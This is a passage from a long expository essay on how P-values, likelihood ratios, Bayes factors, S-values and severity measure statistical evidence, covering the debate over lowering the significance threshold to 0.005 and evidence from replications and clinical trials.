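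Debabrata Basu gave a more extreme example, which Datta and Polson retell. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing one. His statistician selects Sambo, an elephant of average size, with probability 99/100 and each of the others with probability 1/4,900. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is 100/99 times Sambo's weight if Sambo is selected, and 4,900 times Jumbo's weight if the huge Jumbo is selected. The estimator is unbiased, but no single estimate is close to the true total. Requiring every π to exceed a reasonably large δ rules out such cases.

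### When the likelihood itself is wrong

The likelihood in the Robins–Ritov example is correct, and the problem comes from combining it with a prior that ignores π. An analyst who gets the likelihood itself wrong will do no better with a P-value. Suppose someone receives only the 500 test results and treats them as a random sample of the population. He tests the true null hypothesis that half the population is positive. The 130 positives are 10.7 standard errors below the expected 250, so the P-value is practically zero. The likelihood ratio for the best-fitting rate against the null is about 10²⁶, and the Bayes factor against the null with a flat prior on the rate is more than 10²⁴. Collecting more data in the same way would make all three more misleading.

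Mistakes in the data can have the same effect. Suppose the 50 normal observations from the first section came from only 25 patients, each entered twice. Every measure would then have overstated the evidence against the null. The correct z would be 1.39 instead of 1.96, the P-value 0.17 instead of 0.05, the largest likelihood ratio against the null 2.6 instead of 6.8, and the Bayes factor 0.49 instead of 0.92.

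Greenland (2023), in *Connecting Simple and Precise P-values to Complex and Ambiguous Realities*, argues that frequentist, likelihoodist and Bayesian methods all rest on unstated assumptions of this kind, including honest reporting and competent handling of data. He mentions 21 trials that guided medical practice for years but were never carried out. P-values can also miss such problems. If someone alters data to fit a theory, the usual goodness-of-fit test gives a large P-value. Fisher suspected this had happened to Gregor Mendel's data on inheritance, so he looked at the opposite tail and found the fit too close to be credible.

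Greenland thinks measures of support are especially vulnerable to wrong assumptions. A likelihood ratio or posterior probability is sensible only if the analyst excludes hypotheses made to fit the data, such as the hypothesis that someone fabricated the data. The restrictions needed to exclude such hypotheses may be false. A P-value doesn't need a complete list of alternatives, but it does depend on background assumptions, and a small P-value may result from a wrong assumption rather than a false null hypothesis.

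### What randomisation protects

Random assignment can supply the probabilities needed for a P-value without a model of the outcomes. Suppose an investigator picks four of eight patients at random for a treatment. If the treatment affects nobody, each patient would have had the same outcome with or without it. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose the four, so the chance that the four treated patients have the four best outcomes is 1/70, or 0.014. This one-sided P-value is exact whether the outcomes are normal, heavily skewed or related to characteristics that nobody measured.

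The protection depends on the investigator analysing the data with the actual assignment probabilities. If sicker patients had a higher chance of treatment, she has to weight the 70 allocations by their probabilities or compare patients who had equal chances. She also has to choose the test before seeing the results and record every patient's outcome. If patients drop out because the treatment makes them ill, the randomisation no longer determines which outcomes she sees.

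The exact calculation tests only the hypothesis that the treatment affects nobody. To test whether its average effect is zero, she can weight the outcomes in each arm of the trial by the inverse of the assignment probabilities, if the sample is large and none of those probabilities is too close to 0. In an observational study nobody knows the probabilities, so she must estimate them. "Doubly robust" methods combine a model of treatment with a model of outcomes and give consistent estimates if either model is correct, but their P-values can mislead if both are wrong.

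Greenland cites the Robins–Ritov example as a case where methods that obey the likelihood principle fail basic frequency standards even though valid P-values exist. He concludes that criticisms of P-values for violating that principle are open to dispute. The example supports him, since an analyst who followed the principle with a prior that ignores π would lose useful information.

It does not explain why P = 0.05 looks weaker by a Bayes factor. In a large sample, the weighted estimate is approximately normal, and its standard error can be estimated from the data. If the estimate is 1.96 standard errors from the null value, the P-value is 0.05. A Bayesian who sees only the estimate and its standard error, as Robins's compromise allows, can apply the earlier bounds. The largest Bayes factor against the null is again 6.8 over all priors and 2.45 over symmetric single-peaked ones, even though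 the randomised design makes the P-value valid.

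## What P-values measure if they do not measure support

Greenland defends P-values by arguing that readers, rather than P-values, overstate the evidence. This defence depends on what a P-value measures. In *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should*, Greenland (2019) says that it measures compatibility, the absence of conflict between the data and a hypothesis, given the model's other assumptions. A P-value of 1 means the test found no conflict, and a value near 0 means it found a great deal.

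Compatibility is weaker than support. If a coin lands heads on its only toss, the result is compatible with the coin being fair but hardly supports that claim. The hypothesis that the coin lands heads 60% of the time fits the result slightly better. A measure of support has to take such alternative hypotheses into account.

For the 50 observations, the P-value of 0.05 and the null's posterior probability of 0.52 can both be correct because they measure different things. A P-value is therefore not wrong just because it differs from a posterior probability. Greenland still needs a scale to determine how much evidence a P-value of 0.05 provides against the null.

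### Coin tosses as a scale

Greenland's scale is the S-value, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the P-value. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, explain it with a gambler who wants to check that a coin isn't loaded towards heads. If the coin is fair, the chance of s heads in s tosses is (1/2)^s. Setting this equal to the P-value and solving for s gives

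s = −log₂ P.

For P = 0.05, the S-value is 4.3 bits, so the result is about as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin. For P = 0.005, it is 7.6 bits, which is equivalent to between seven and eight heads in a row. Rafi and Greenland compare four heads to a trial in which all four patients recover from an illness that half of patients survive untreated, a result that would lead few doctors to recommend the treatment.

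The S-value also corrects a distortion in the P-value's scale. P-values of 0.90 and 0.9999 are as far apart as 0.10 and 0.0001, but the first pair differs by 0.15 bits and the second by about 10. Values of 0.06 and 0.03, on opposite sides of the usual threshold, differ by one bit, the information from one fair coin toss.

Rafi and Greenland apply the scale to a study of antidepressant prescriptions during pregnancy. After adjustment for other factors, the rate of autism diagnoses was 61% higher among exposed children (95% interval for the rate ratio, 0.997 to 2.59). The P-value for no association was 0.0505, and the researchers reported no association. But their data contained 4.3 bits of information against equal rates and only 1.4 bits against a doubled rate. The data were therefore more compatible with a doubled rate than with no association, although the P-value cannot show whether the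 drugs or some bias in the study raised the rate.

For the 50 observations, the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0 to 0.554 standard deviations, and the data contain 4.3 bits of information against each end. An investigator who reports P = 0.05 for a mean of 0 could report the same P-value for a mean twice her estimate. Greenland prefers the term "compatibility interval" because "confidence" suggests more certainty than the assumptions usually justify.

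The coin analogy still makes a P-value look too strong by a likelihoodist's standard. A two-headed coin is 16 times as likely as a fair coin to give four heads. For z = 1.96, no rival mean makes the data more than 6.8 times as probable as the null does, which is less than the ratio of 8 that three heads would give. The last column of this table gives the number of heads that would produce the same likelihood ratio for a two-headed coin over a fair one.

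| P-value | S-value (bits) | Largest likelihood ratio against the null | Heads giving the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.005 | 7.6 | 51.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 1,935 | 10.9 |

The gap comes from tail areas. Four heads is the most extreme result that four tosses can give, so its tail area includes no other result, whereas the tail area for z = 1.96 also includes every larger z. Someone who objects to tail areas in the P-value will therefore object to the S-value too.

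S-values also don't add up across studies as runs of heads do. Three runs of four heads make twelve heads, which a fair coin gives with probability 1 in 4,096. Three independent studies with P = 0.05 have S-values that add up to 13 bits, but a study contributes 1.4 bits on average even when its null is true. Greenland and Rafi (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Interpretation of S-values*, correct an earlier description of S-values as additive and explain how to allow for this noise. For the three studies, their method gives a combined P-value of 0.006, or 7.3 bits. A test that assumes the same effect in every study would give a P-value of about 0.0007 if the studies were equally precise and their estimates had the same sign.

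### Wider hypotheses with smaller P-values

Schervish (1996), in *P Values*, raised a more basic objection, which does not depend on choosing a likelihood ratio or a posterior probability as the standard. He argued that if one hypothesis implies another, the data must support the implied hypothesis at least as much, and he called a measure that satisfies this rule coherent. P-values can violate it. A mean that is exactly 0 is also 0 or less, yet for the 50 observations, the P-value is 0.05 for "exactly 0" and only 0.025 for "0 or less".

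The problem came up in court when the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The plaintiff's expert had to explain to the judge why he preferred a one-sided test, with a P-value of 0.037, to a two-sided test, with a P-value of 0.074.

Some statisticians say that point and one-sided hypotheses are too different to compare. Schervish answered that interval hypotheses connect them. Suppose that x is one observation from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the hypothesis places the mean between a and b. If x is at or above the middle of the interval, the standard P-value is

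P = Φ(a − x) + Φ(b − x).

This formula comes from the most powerful test among those that reject false hypotheses at least as often as true ones. When *a* equals *b*, it gives the ordinary two-sided P-value. As *a* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the one-sided P-value. The P-value changes smoothly between these extremes, so no natural boundary divides the hypotheses into separate kinds.

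For x = 2.18 and the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the formula gives

Φ(−2.68) + Φ(−1.68) = 0.0037 + 0.0465 = 0.0502.

The interval from −0.82 to 0.52 contains all of these values and more, but its P-value is smaller:

Φ(−3.00) + Φ(−1.66) = 0.0013 + 0.0485 = 0.0498.

An investigator testing both hypotheses at the 5% level would conclude that the mean is not between −0.82 and 0.52 but still allow that it may be between −0.5 and 0.5.

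Widening the interval moves its upper end closer to the observation, which adds 0.0020 to the P-value, and its lower end farther away, which subtracts 0.0023. Schervish considered whether the subtraction might be a penalty for including values far from the data, but he rejected this reading because he found other distributions for which adding distant values leaves the P-value unchanged.

### Distance to the nearest allowed value

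Greenland replies that the incoherence affects only decision P-values, the kind Schervish's formula produces. A decision P-value is the smallest error rate at which a test designed for good long-run performance would reject the hypothesis. A divergence P-value starts from the distance between the data and the nearest value that the hypothesis allows, and gives where that distance falls in a reference distribution. The two are identical for a point null with normal data, which is why few textbooks distinguish them.

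For an interval hypothesis and normal data, the divergence P-value is the largest two-sided P-value of any point in the interval. When x is 2.18, the nearest point in the narrower interval is 0.5, which is 1.68 standard errors away and has a P-value of 0.093. The nearest point in the wider interval is 0.52, which has a P-value of 0.097. Widening an interval never increases the distance to its nearest point, so it never lowers the divergence P-value. For the 50 observations, "exactly 0" and "0 or less" both have a divergence P-value of 0.05, because 0 is the nearest allowed value in both cases.

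Schervish had already considered this solution and dismissed it as "simple-minded". It gives a P-value of 1 to every interval that contains the estimate, however narrow or wide, so he thought it was of little use as a measure of support. Greenland agrees that it does not measure support. If an observation is exactly 0, the hypotheses "0 or less" and "0 or more" both get a P-value of 1, and he sees nothing wrong with calling the observation fully compatible with both.

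Divergence P-values are coherent, but using them sacrifices some statistical power. A divergence P-value can be up to twice the corresponding decision P-value, so an investigator who rejects at the same threshold will detect fewer real effects. Power could drop from 80% to about 70%. Greenland considers this a poor reason to prefer decision P-values for summarizing one data set, since a factor of two is only one bit of information. An investigator making many accept-or-reject decisions may reasonably give the loss more weight.

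Interval hypotheses also help with the problem of large samples. Suppose that a mean within 0.05 standard deviations of 0 is negligible, and that studies with 50 and 10,000 observations both report P = 0.05 for the hypothesis that the mean is exactly 0. The divergence P-value for the hypothesis that the mean is negligible is 0.11 in the smaller study. In the larger one, it is 1, because the observed average of 0.02 lies inside the interval. Greenland recommends such hypotheses to those who complain that P-values are too sensitive in large samples. Interval hypotheses do not address Lindley's question of whether the effect is exactly 0. A P-value of 1 also does not support the claim that the effect is negligible, since the hypothesis that the mean is between 0.01 and 0.03 has a P-value of 1 in the larger study too.

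With normal data and a known standard deviation, divergence P-values rank hypotheses in the same order as a likelihoodist who scores each one by its best-fitting value. If that value is d standard errors from the estimate, its likelihood is exp(−d²/2) times the overall maximum, and both this fraction and the P-value fall as d grows. Greenland himself describes the maximum likelihood over a set of values as a coherent measure of support. In this simple case, the remaining dispute is about the scale and what the numbers mean.

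### Bayes factors can break the same rule

Schervish's rule also raises a difficulty for critics of P-values. As Greenland notes, Michael Lavine and Schervish pointed out in 1999 that Bayes factors can have similar problems. An example with three hypotheses shows how.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of the data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If A is false, the average probability of the data is (0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1)/0.9, or 0.011, so the Bayes factor in favour of A is 1/0.011, or 90. If "A or B" is true, the average probability is (0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0)/0.9, or 0.111. The only alternative is C, under which the data have a probability of 0.1, so the Bayes factor in favour of "A or B" is 0.111/0.1, or 1.1. The Bayes factor for A is therefore about 80 times the one for "A or B", even though A implies "A or B".

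The data rule out B, so A and "A or B" have the same posterior probability, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.91. Posterior probabilities always follow Schervish's rule, since a hypothesis cannot be more probable than one it implies. The Bayes factors differ because they measure how far the data changed the odds. The probability of A rose from 0.1 to 0.91, while that of "A or B" rose only from 0.9 to 0.91.

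The 50 observations produce the same reversal. With the original spike and normal prior, the Bayes factor against a mean of exactly 0 is 0.92, so the data slightly favour that value. The probability that the mean is 0 or less falls from 0.75 before the data to 0.53 after, so the Bayes factor against that hypothesis is 2.6. The wider hypothesis does worse because it includes negative means, which the data count against.

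A critic who rejects decision P-values for incoherence must therefore reject Bayes factors as measures of support for the same reason. She can keep the Bayes factor as a measure of change, as Kass and Raftery already do when they define evidence as the factor that multiplies the prior odds. But then she can't object when a defender of P-values says that P-values also measure something other than support.

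### Lavine's examples and Greenland's concessions

Lavine argued in a 2022 article that P-values do not measure evidence at all. Greenland answered that the article's examples relied on decision P-values and on standards of evidence taken from likelihood theory. Lavine, Gasbarra, Kenneth Rice and Bickel then commented on Greenland's paper. In his rejoinder, Greenland writes that none of them appeared to reject the distinction between divergence and decision P-values, but he concedes points to Lavine and Rice.

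One of Lavine's examples, as Greenland describes it, concerns a single observation between 0 and 1. The model gives a probability of only 0.08 to values between 0.1 and 0.9 and puts the rest near the two ends. The observation is 0.5, which is the model's mean. A P-value based on distance from the mean is therefore 1, indicating perfect compatibility, although the model made a middle value very unlikely. Greenland concedes that distance from the mean is a "woefully insensitive" measure here. A divergence based on the likelihood gives P = 0.08, or 3.6 bits, which he thinks is about right.

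Lavine's next example applies a nonlinear transformation to the data that leaves 0.5 unchanged but changes the shape of the distribution around it, and the likelihood-based P-value rises from 0.08 to 1. Greenland finds both values reasonable because the two distributions look very different. This is hard to accept if the P-value is meant to measure evidence against the hypothesis, since the event and the hypothesis are the same and only the units have changed. Such a transformation cannot change the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses. Greenland avoids the difficulty in his main paper by considering only means and regression coefficients in well-behaved models, which he says cover the vast majority of methods in medical research.

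Lavine also objected to treating a ranking as evidence. A P-value ranks a result among the possible results but discards the distances between them. Greenland replies that people use rankings as evidence all the time, such as when an employer hires someone who graduated in the top tenth of a class. He agrees that no employer should rely on the ranking alone, and that any single statistic is only one piece of evidence, often a minor one.

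Gasbarra was concerned that a divergence can count against a model but never for it. Greenland accepts this and cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute theories but not confirm them. Rice pointed out that P-values are not entirely free of alternatives, because an analyst chooses a test statistic for its sensitivity to particular departures from the model. Greenland admits that he has sometimes wrongly said otherwise. His remaining claim is that a P-value, unlike a likelihood ratio, does not require a precise alternative.

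### Severity

Mayo wants a standard of evidence stronger than compatibility but does not want to assign probabilities to hypotheses. In her view, data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. She argues in *P-values overstate the evidence against the null* (Error Statistics, 2014) that when a sound P-value and a posterior probability disagree, the disagreement counts against the posterior.

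For the 50 observations, the severity of the claim that the mean is at most 0.2 standard deviations is the probability of an average larger than the observed 0.277 if the mean were exactly 0.2. The difference of 0.077 is 0.55 standard errors, so the severity is 1 − Φ(0.55), or 0.29. If the mean were slightly above 0.2, the investigator would still have seen an average at least as favourable to the claim about 71% of the time. The claim has therefore passed only a weak test, and the stronger claim that the mean is exactly 0 cannot have passed a more severe test. Yet the posterior probability that the mean is exactly 0 is 0.52. By contrast, the claim that the mean is above 0 has a severity of 0.975.

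Greenland and Rafi object that severity is an ordinary P-value with a different name. The 0.29 is the one-sided P-value for the hypothesis that the mean is at most 0.2, whichever null the investigator originally tested. It also does not reflect how carefully she ran the study. A trial in which the doctors knew which patients had received the drug could yield the same severity as a blinded one, though few researchers would call it an equally severe test.

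Berger and Sellke also objected to calling P-values error rates. Error Statistics' *Are P Values Error Probabilities?* (2014) quotes Gibbons and Pratt, who had defended the link in 1975 by writing that a reported P-value lets each reader apply his own maximum error rate. Greenland agrees with Berger and Sellke, arguing that a P-value of 0.25 is an error rate only for someone who chose a threshold of exactly 0.25 beforehand, and he doubts that such a person exists.

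Bayesians can also object that severity ignores relevant prior information. The severity of 0.975 equals the posterior probability that the mean is above 0 only for someone who starts with a flat prior. An investigator who knows more can get a very different posterior probability. In the earlier example of a company screening compounds, suppose one compound appears beneficial with a two-sided P-value of 0.001. The claim that it has a positive effect has a severity of 0.9995, yet at least half of the compounds with P-values that small are inactive.

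A defender of severity can answer that this frequency describes the company's stock of compounds, not how well the company has tested any one of them. That distinction is fair, and it gives the company a reason to retest the promising compounds. But the company still needs the frequency to decide how many to retest before paying for clinical trials.

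## From the calculations to a stricter threshold

In 2016 the American Statistical Association advised scientists not to base conclusions only on whether a P-value passes a threshold, but it recommended no particular replacement. A year later, 72 researchers, including James Berger, Sellke and Wagenmakers, called for a change that journals could make at once. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposed lowering the default threshold for claiming a new discovery from 0.05 to 0.005 and calling results between the two "suggestive".

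They gave two reasons for lowering the threshold to 0.005. First, a P-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor against the null of only about 2.5 to 3.4, whereas 0.005 corresponds to one between 14 and 26. Second, in fields where most null hypotheses are true, a threshold of 0.05 produces too many false positives. They did not want journals to reject papers whose results were only suggestive, and their proposal did not apply to replications or to fields that already had stricter thresholds.

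### Where the Bayes factors come from

A Bayes factor requires an alternative, and Benjamin and colleagues used four. One came from another signatory, Johnson (2013), in *Revised standards for statistical evidence*, who had proposed the same threshold four years earlier. Three of the four put half the prior probability m standard errors above the null value and half m below it. For such a prior, the Bayes factor against the null is

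B = ½ exp(−m²/2) × [exp(mz) + exp(−mz)].

A two-sided P-value of 0.005 corresponds to z = 2.81.

| Alternative | P = 0.05 | P = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| m equal to the observed z | 3.4 | 25.7 |
| m = 2.63, an effect that a 5% test detects 75% of the time | 2.7 | 25.3 |
| m = 2.81, Johnson's alternative for a 0.005 test | 2.4 | 25.7 |
| The bound 1/(−e p ln p) | 2.5 | 13.9 |

The first row gives the bound for symmetric priors. Benjamin and colleagues consider the second row typical of the effects researchers implicitly assume when they design a study. Error Statistics disputes this, arguing that researchers may want a good chance of detecting an effect even if they don't think it is plausible.

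More conventional priors give smaller Bayes factors. With the normal prior that Berger and Sellke used for the 50 observations, the Bayes factor is 0.92 at P = 0.05 and 6.7 at P = 0.005. A stricter fixed threshold also raises the sample size at which the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox appears but does not remove it. Under the same prior, data with P = 0.05 begin to favour the null at about 42 observations, and data with P = 0.005 do so at about 2,600.

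### Johnson's derivation

Johnson wanted a way of choosing the alternative that did not depend on anyone's opinion. He looked for the one that gives the Bayes factor the best chance of exceeding a chosen level γ, whatever the true mean is. In a one-sided test of a normal mean, an alternative d standard errors above the null value gives a Bayes factor of exp(zd − d²/2). This exceeds γ when

z > (ln γ)/d + d/2.

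The best alternative makes the right-hand side as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives d = √(2 ln γ), and the z required is then √(2 ln γ) as well. A Bayesian who uses this alternative rejects the null for exactly the same data as a frequentist whose critical value is z, provided that

γ = exp(z²/2).

For a one-sided 5% test, z is 1.645 and γ is 3.87. A two-sided test splits the prior between d and −d, which halves the Bayes factor. A two-sided 0.005 test therefore has γ = ½ exp(2.81²/2), or 25.7.

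Johnson repeated the calculation for other common tests. Tests at the 5% level corresponded to Bayes factors of 3 to 5, and tests at the 0.5% level corresponded to Bayes factors of 25 to 50. At even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 3 to 5 leaves the null with a probability of 17% to 25%. He concluded that if half of all tested nulls are true, the same share of marginally significant findings is false, and that other default priors would give a higher figure.

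The formula for γ is the maximum likelihood ratio from Berger and Sellke's calculations. Johnson therefore gives a new reason for using the alternative most favourable to rejection, but no new estimate of how strong the evidence is. His alternative also moves towards the null value as the sample grows, much as Bartlett suggested. Johnson accepts that this violates the likelihood principle if the sample size is treated as fixed. He defends it by arguing that few researchers would collect 100,000 observations to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. But with γ fixed at 25.7, an estimate of exactly 0 favours the null by about 50 to 1 whether the sample has five observations or 5,000.

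### False positives at odds of ten to one

The second argument for 0.005 counts errors across a whole field. If φ is the share of tested nulls that are true and α is the threshold, the false positive rate, meaning the share of significant findings whose null is true, is

αφ/[αφ + power × (1 − φ)].

Suppose ten null hypotheses are true for every one that is false. At a threshold of 0.05, testing the ten true nulls yields an average of 0.5 significant results. Testing the false one yields at most one, so at least a third of significant findings are false positives. At a threshold of 0.005, the minimum share of false positives falls to about 5%. Lower power raises both percentages.

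| Power | False positive rate at 0.05 | False positive rate at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 5% |
| 80% | 38% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 71% | 20% |

Each row of this table holds power fixed, but a stricter threshold lowers a given study's power. A study with 80% power at 0.05 has about 50% at 0.005, so the share of significant results that are false positives falls from 38% to 9%. Restoring 80% power takes about 70% more observations, because the required sample size is proportional to (z + 0.84)², where z is the critical value.

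As in the simulated drug trials, a finding right at the threshold is less secure than these averages over all significant findings suggest. At prior odds of ten to one for the null, a P-value of exactly 0.05 leaves the odds at least 3 to 1 in the null's favour. At exactly 0.005, a Bayes factor of 26 makes the odds only 2.6 to 1 against it, a point that Error Statistics credits to the psychologist Richard Morey. The null then still has a probability of 0.28, or 0.42 if the Bayes factor is 14. Someone who accepts these prior odds should not regard a single result at the new threshold as established.

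Benjamin and colleagues based the odds of ten to one on prediction markets in psychology, in which researchers bet on which findings will replicate, and on an analysis of replication results in the same field. They add that others have suggested similar odds for cancer trials, and that real effects are probably much rarer among hypotheses tested in preclinical biomedical research. In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) trace the psychology estimate to a model of publication bias fitted to 73 studies. They object that such odds mean little until someone specifies whether they describe all of science, one discipline or one researcher.

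The estimate matters because dividing the null's prior odds by ten has the same effect on the false positive rate as dividing the threshold by ten. In a field where half the nulls are true and power is 80%, the 0.05 threshold already gives a false positive rate of 6%. The case for 0.005 is therefore strong for fields that mostly test unlikely hypotheses and weak for those that mostly test well-supported ones.

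Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, also object that the share of true nulls in a pool does not give the probability that a particular null is true. This objection is weaker against a threshold than against a verdict on one study, because a threshold is a policy for the whole pool. But setting that policy still requires a reasonable estimate of the pool's composition.

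### Justifying the threshold or removing it

Lakens and his 87 co-authors agree that a single P-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence against a null, but they deny that a threshold of 0.005 follows. The Bayes factor range of 14 to 26 assumes a point null and a two-sided test, and other tests would imply other thresholds. A Bayes factor of 25 also supports a specific alternative, such as an effect of 2.81 standard errors, over an effect of zero, whereas a P-value of 0.005 justifies only the more modest conclusion that the effect is not zero. They see no reason why a limit on error rates should match a conventional label for Bayes factors.

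Wagenmakers and Gronau, in *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XV*, answer that researchers nearly always use P-values to test point nulls, usually with two-sided tests. They ask what definition of evidence their critics have in mind when they call P = 0.05 weak. They stress that the published Bayes factors are upper bounds, so a reasonable prior would make the evidence even weaker.

They note that a Bayes factor of 14 lowers a null's probability from 50% to 6.7%, and they doubt that anyone should confidently reject a null whose probability is still above 10%. Yet they would personally advocate a threshold of 0.01, at which the −e p ln p bound puts the null's probability at 11% or more. The calculations show that 0.05 is lenient for a point null, but they do not determine which threshold should replace it.

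Lakens and colleagues also expect the stricter threshold to do harm. Larger original studies would leave less money for replications. Researchers might rely even more on students and online volunteers, and avoid studies that need rare patients or long follow-ups. Lakens and colleagues would have each researcher choose a threshold before collecting data, justify it by the consequences of false positives and false negatives, and stop using the label "statistically significant". Benjamin and colleagues had already agreed that the ideal threshold depends on prior odds, study design and the consequences of errors, but they wanted a common default because readers benefit from a consistent benchmark. Bayes factors can't settle the two groups' main disagreement, which is whether researchers can be trusted to set their own standard.

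Amrhein and Greenland (2017), in *Remove, rather than redefine, statistical significance*, want no threshold at all. They predict that a stricter one would intensify selective reporting and increase the bias in published effects. If the true effect is one standard error, for example, estimates that reach P < 0.05 exaggerate it by a factor of 2.5 on average, and those that reach P < 0.005 by a factor of 3.2. Researchers would have to collect larger samples to reduce the exaggeration. Amrhein and Greenland would publish every honestly reported study and treat its P-value as a continuous measure of compatibility, or replace it with an S-value or a likelihood ratio.

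Many of the 72 signatories also preferred other methods to significance tests, but they saw no agreement on a replacement. In 2019 two of them described the 0.005 threshold as a temporary step and discouraged its long-term use. They advised researchers to report the Bayes factor bound, 1/(−e p ln p), beside each P-value. They thought it better still for researchers to state and defend their prior odds before seeing the data, then multiply those odds by the bound. With prior odds of 1 to 2 for an effect, P = 0.05 gives final odds of at most 1.2 to 1.

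The bound adds no information to the P-value, but readers are unlikely to mistake a bound of 2.5 for odds of 19 to 1. They could still mistake the bound for the actual Bayes factor.

### Judging one method by another's standard

Mayo and Hand accept a lower threshold where the context calls for one, but they object to choosing it so that P-values match Bayesian quantities. They argue that if the two disagree, one could equally say that posterior probabilities understate the evidence. They quote the statistician Stephen Senn, who compares demanding a 95% posterior probability to replacing a police force's minimum height of 6 feet with a minimum weight of 6 stone.

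Error Statistics quotes a more technical version of the complaint from Senn. Jeffreys placed a lump of prior probability on the null because he thought simpler hypotheses deserved an advantage. Senn says that a Bayesian who has given the null that advantage should accept whichever hypothesis ends up more probable, without also requiring its probability to reach 95%. By that rule, if the prior odds are even, a Bayes factor of 2.5 for the alternative is enough to prefer it. However, the rule treats both errors as equally harmful, and a scientist who thinks false discoveries do more damage can reasonably require stronger evidence.

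This criticism applies to the first argument for 0.005 but not fully to the second. The false positive rate is the share of significant findings that are wrong, and a frequentist can care about that without treating posterior probabilities as evidence. She needs only the share of null hypotheses that are true, but the critics say nobody knows it.

Mayo and Hand are more worried by proposals to remove thresholds. They argue that a claim has not been tested unless the researcher says beforehand which outcomes would fail to support it. They cite Scott Harkonen, a drug company chief executive convicted of wire fraud over a misleading press release. After his company's drug missed its main goal and ten secondary ones, he announced a survival benefit found by searching through subgroups. In a later appeal, his side argued that the American Statistical Association's principles contradicted the government's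 case.

A 2019 editorial in the association's journal went further and told researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". The association's president then set up a task force, which concluded in 2021 that P-values and significance tests, properly used, "are important tools that should not be abandoned".

### The record of published tests

Wetzels and colleagues compared P-values and Bayes factors on real data in *Statistical Evidence in Experimental Psychology* (2011). They calculated a Bayes factor, using a default prior, for each of 855 t tests from two psychology journals' 2007 issues. The two measures almost always favoured the same hypothesis. But in 70% of the tests with P between 0.01 and 0.05, the Bayes factor was less than 3 to 1, which counts as only "anecdotal" evidence.

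The comparison shows that the disagreement is common at the sample sizes psychologists use. It cannot show how many of the nulls were true, because the P-value and the Bayes factor are calculated from the same t statistic and the Bayes factor assumes a point null. The result also depends on the prior. When Johnson reanalysed 765 of these tests with his own alternative hypotheses, P-values of 0.05 corresponded to Bayes factors of around 5.

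Johnson also plotted the significant P-values from this collection and judged that those above 0.01 were spread almost evenly, as they would be if the nulls were true. He inferred that most results between 0.01 and 0.05 probably came from true nulls, though he conceded that the tests were not a random sample from any meaningful population. A true null produces a P-value above 0.05 about 24 times as often as one between 0.01 and 0.05. His inference therefore seems to require that many nonsignificant results went unpublished, or that researchers kept reanalysing their data until P fell below 0.05. Both are reporting problems that a new threshold might not fix.

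### Replication rates

Replications provide evidence that does not depend on a prior. Benjamin and colleagues used two projects that repeated published experiments, and counted a replication as successful if it found an effect in the same direction as the original, with P < 0.05.

| Field | Original studies | Success rate, original P below 0.005 | Success rate, original P from 0.005 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
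| Psychology | 93 | 50% | 24% |
| Experimental economics | 16 | 85% | 44% |

Lakens and colleagues recounted the psychology results and got 23 successes out of 47 and 11 out of 45. The difference has a P-value of 0.015, so it is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. They also pointed out that researchers who try several analyses until one is significant will often get a P-value just under 0.05. Such results would replicate poorly whatever the threshold, and under a new rule they might cluster just under 0.005 instead.

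The rates are good evidence that a new finding with P near 0.05 is unreliable in these fields, but much weaker evidence about exact nulls. If the replications had a 90% chance of detecting any real effect, a success rate of 24% would mean that about three quarters of the original findings came from true nulls. But a pattern close to the one in psychology can also arise when no effect is exactly zero. If true effects follow a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of one standard error, then in replications of the same size as the originals, a finding with z = 2.3 would replicate 25% of the time and one with z = 3.5 would replicate 43% of the time.

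### Evidence from 23,551 clinical trials

The largest of these data sets comes from medicine and contains the main efficacy results of 23,551 trials in the Cochrane database, a collection of systematic reviews. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) analyzed it in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*. Their coauthors include Greenland and two of the 72 signatories, Guido Imbens and Steven Goodman. They estimate that the great majority of trials have far less power to detect the actual effect than the 80% or 90% their designers planned for. As a result, significant estimates tend to seriously exaggerate the benefit, nonsignificant results often hide important effects, and replications often fail to reach significance.

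In the lecture *A New Look at P-values for RCTs*, van Zwet sets out the model used by van Zwet, Schwab and colleagues (2024). Each trial's z is the true effect divided by the standard error, plus random error with a standard deviation of 1. Nobody observes the true effect in any one trial, but the spread of z across thousands of trials shows how large the true effects generally are. In the blog post *Understanding p-values* (2024), one of the study's authors describes two ways to read a P-value and calls both valid. A reader can assume a zero effect, as in the usual definition, or average over the estimated distribution of effects in earlier trials.

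The second reading bases the prior for a trial's result on data, but the data cannot separate exact nulls from tiny effects. If some treatments do nothing, their z values have a standard deviation of 1. If those treatments instead have small effects, with a standard deviation of a tenth of a standard error, their z values have a standard deviation of 1.005. Even with thousands of trials, an analyst who does not know the shape of the other effects could hardly tell the two cases apart. Berger and Sellke's result for small intervals showed that the difference also matters little for a Bayes factor.

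The low power of real trials is another problem for the proposed threshold. Benjamin and colleagues calculated Bayes factors of 14 to 26 at P = 0.005 by assuming effects of more than two and a half standard errors or by using an upper bound. If a treatment that works typically has an effect of only one standard error in either direction, the Bayes factor against an exact null is 2.2 at P = 0.05 and 5.0 at P = 0.005.

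## Evidence measures that are likelihood ratios and also control error rates

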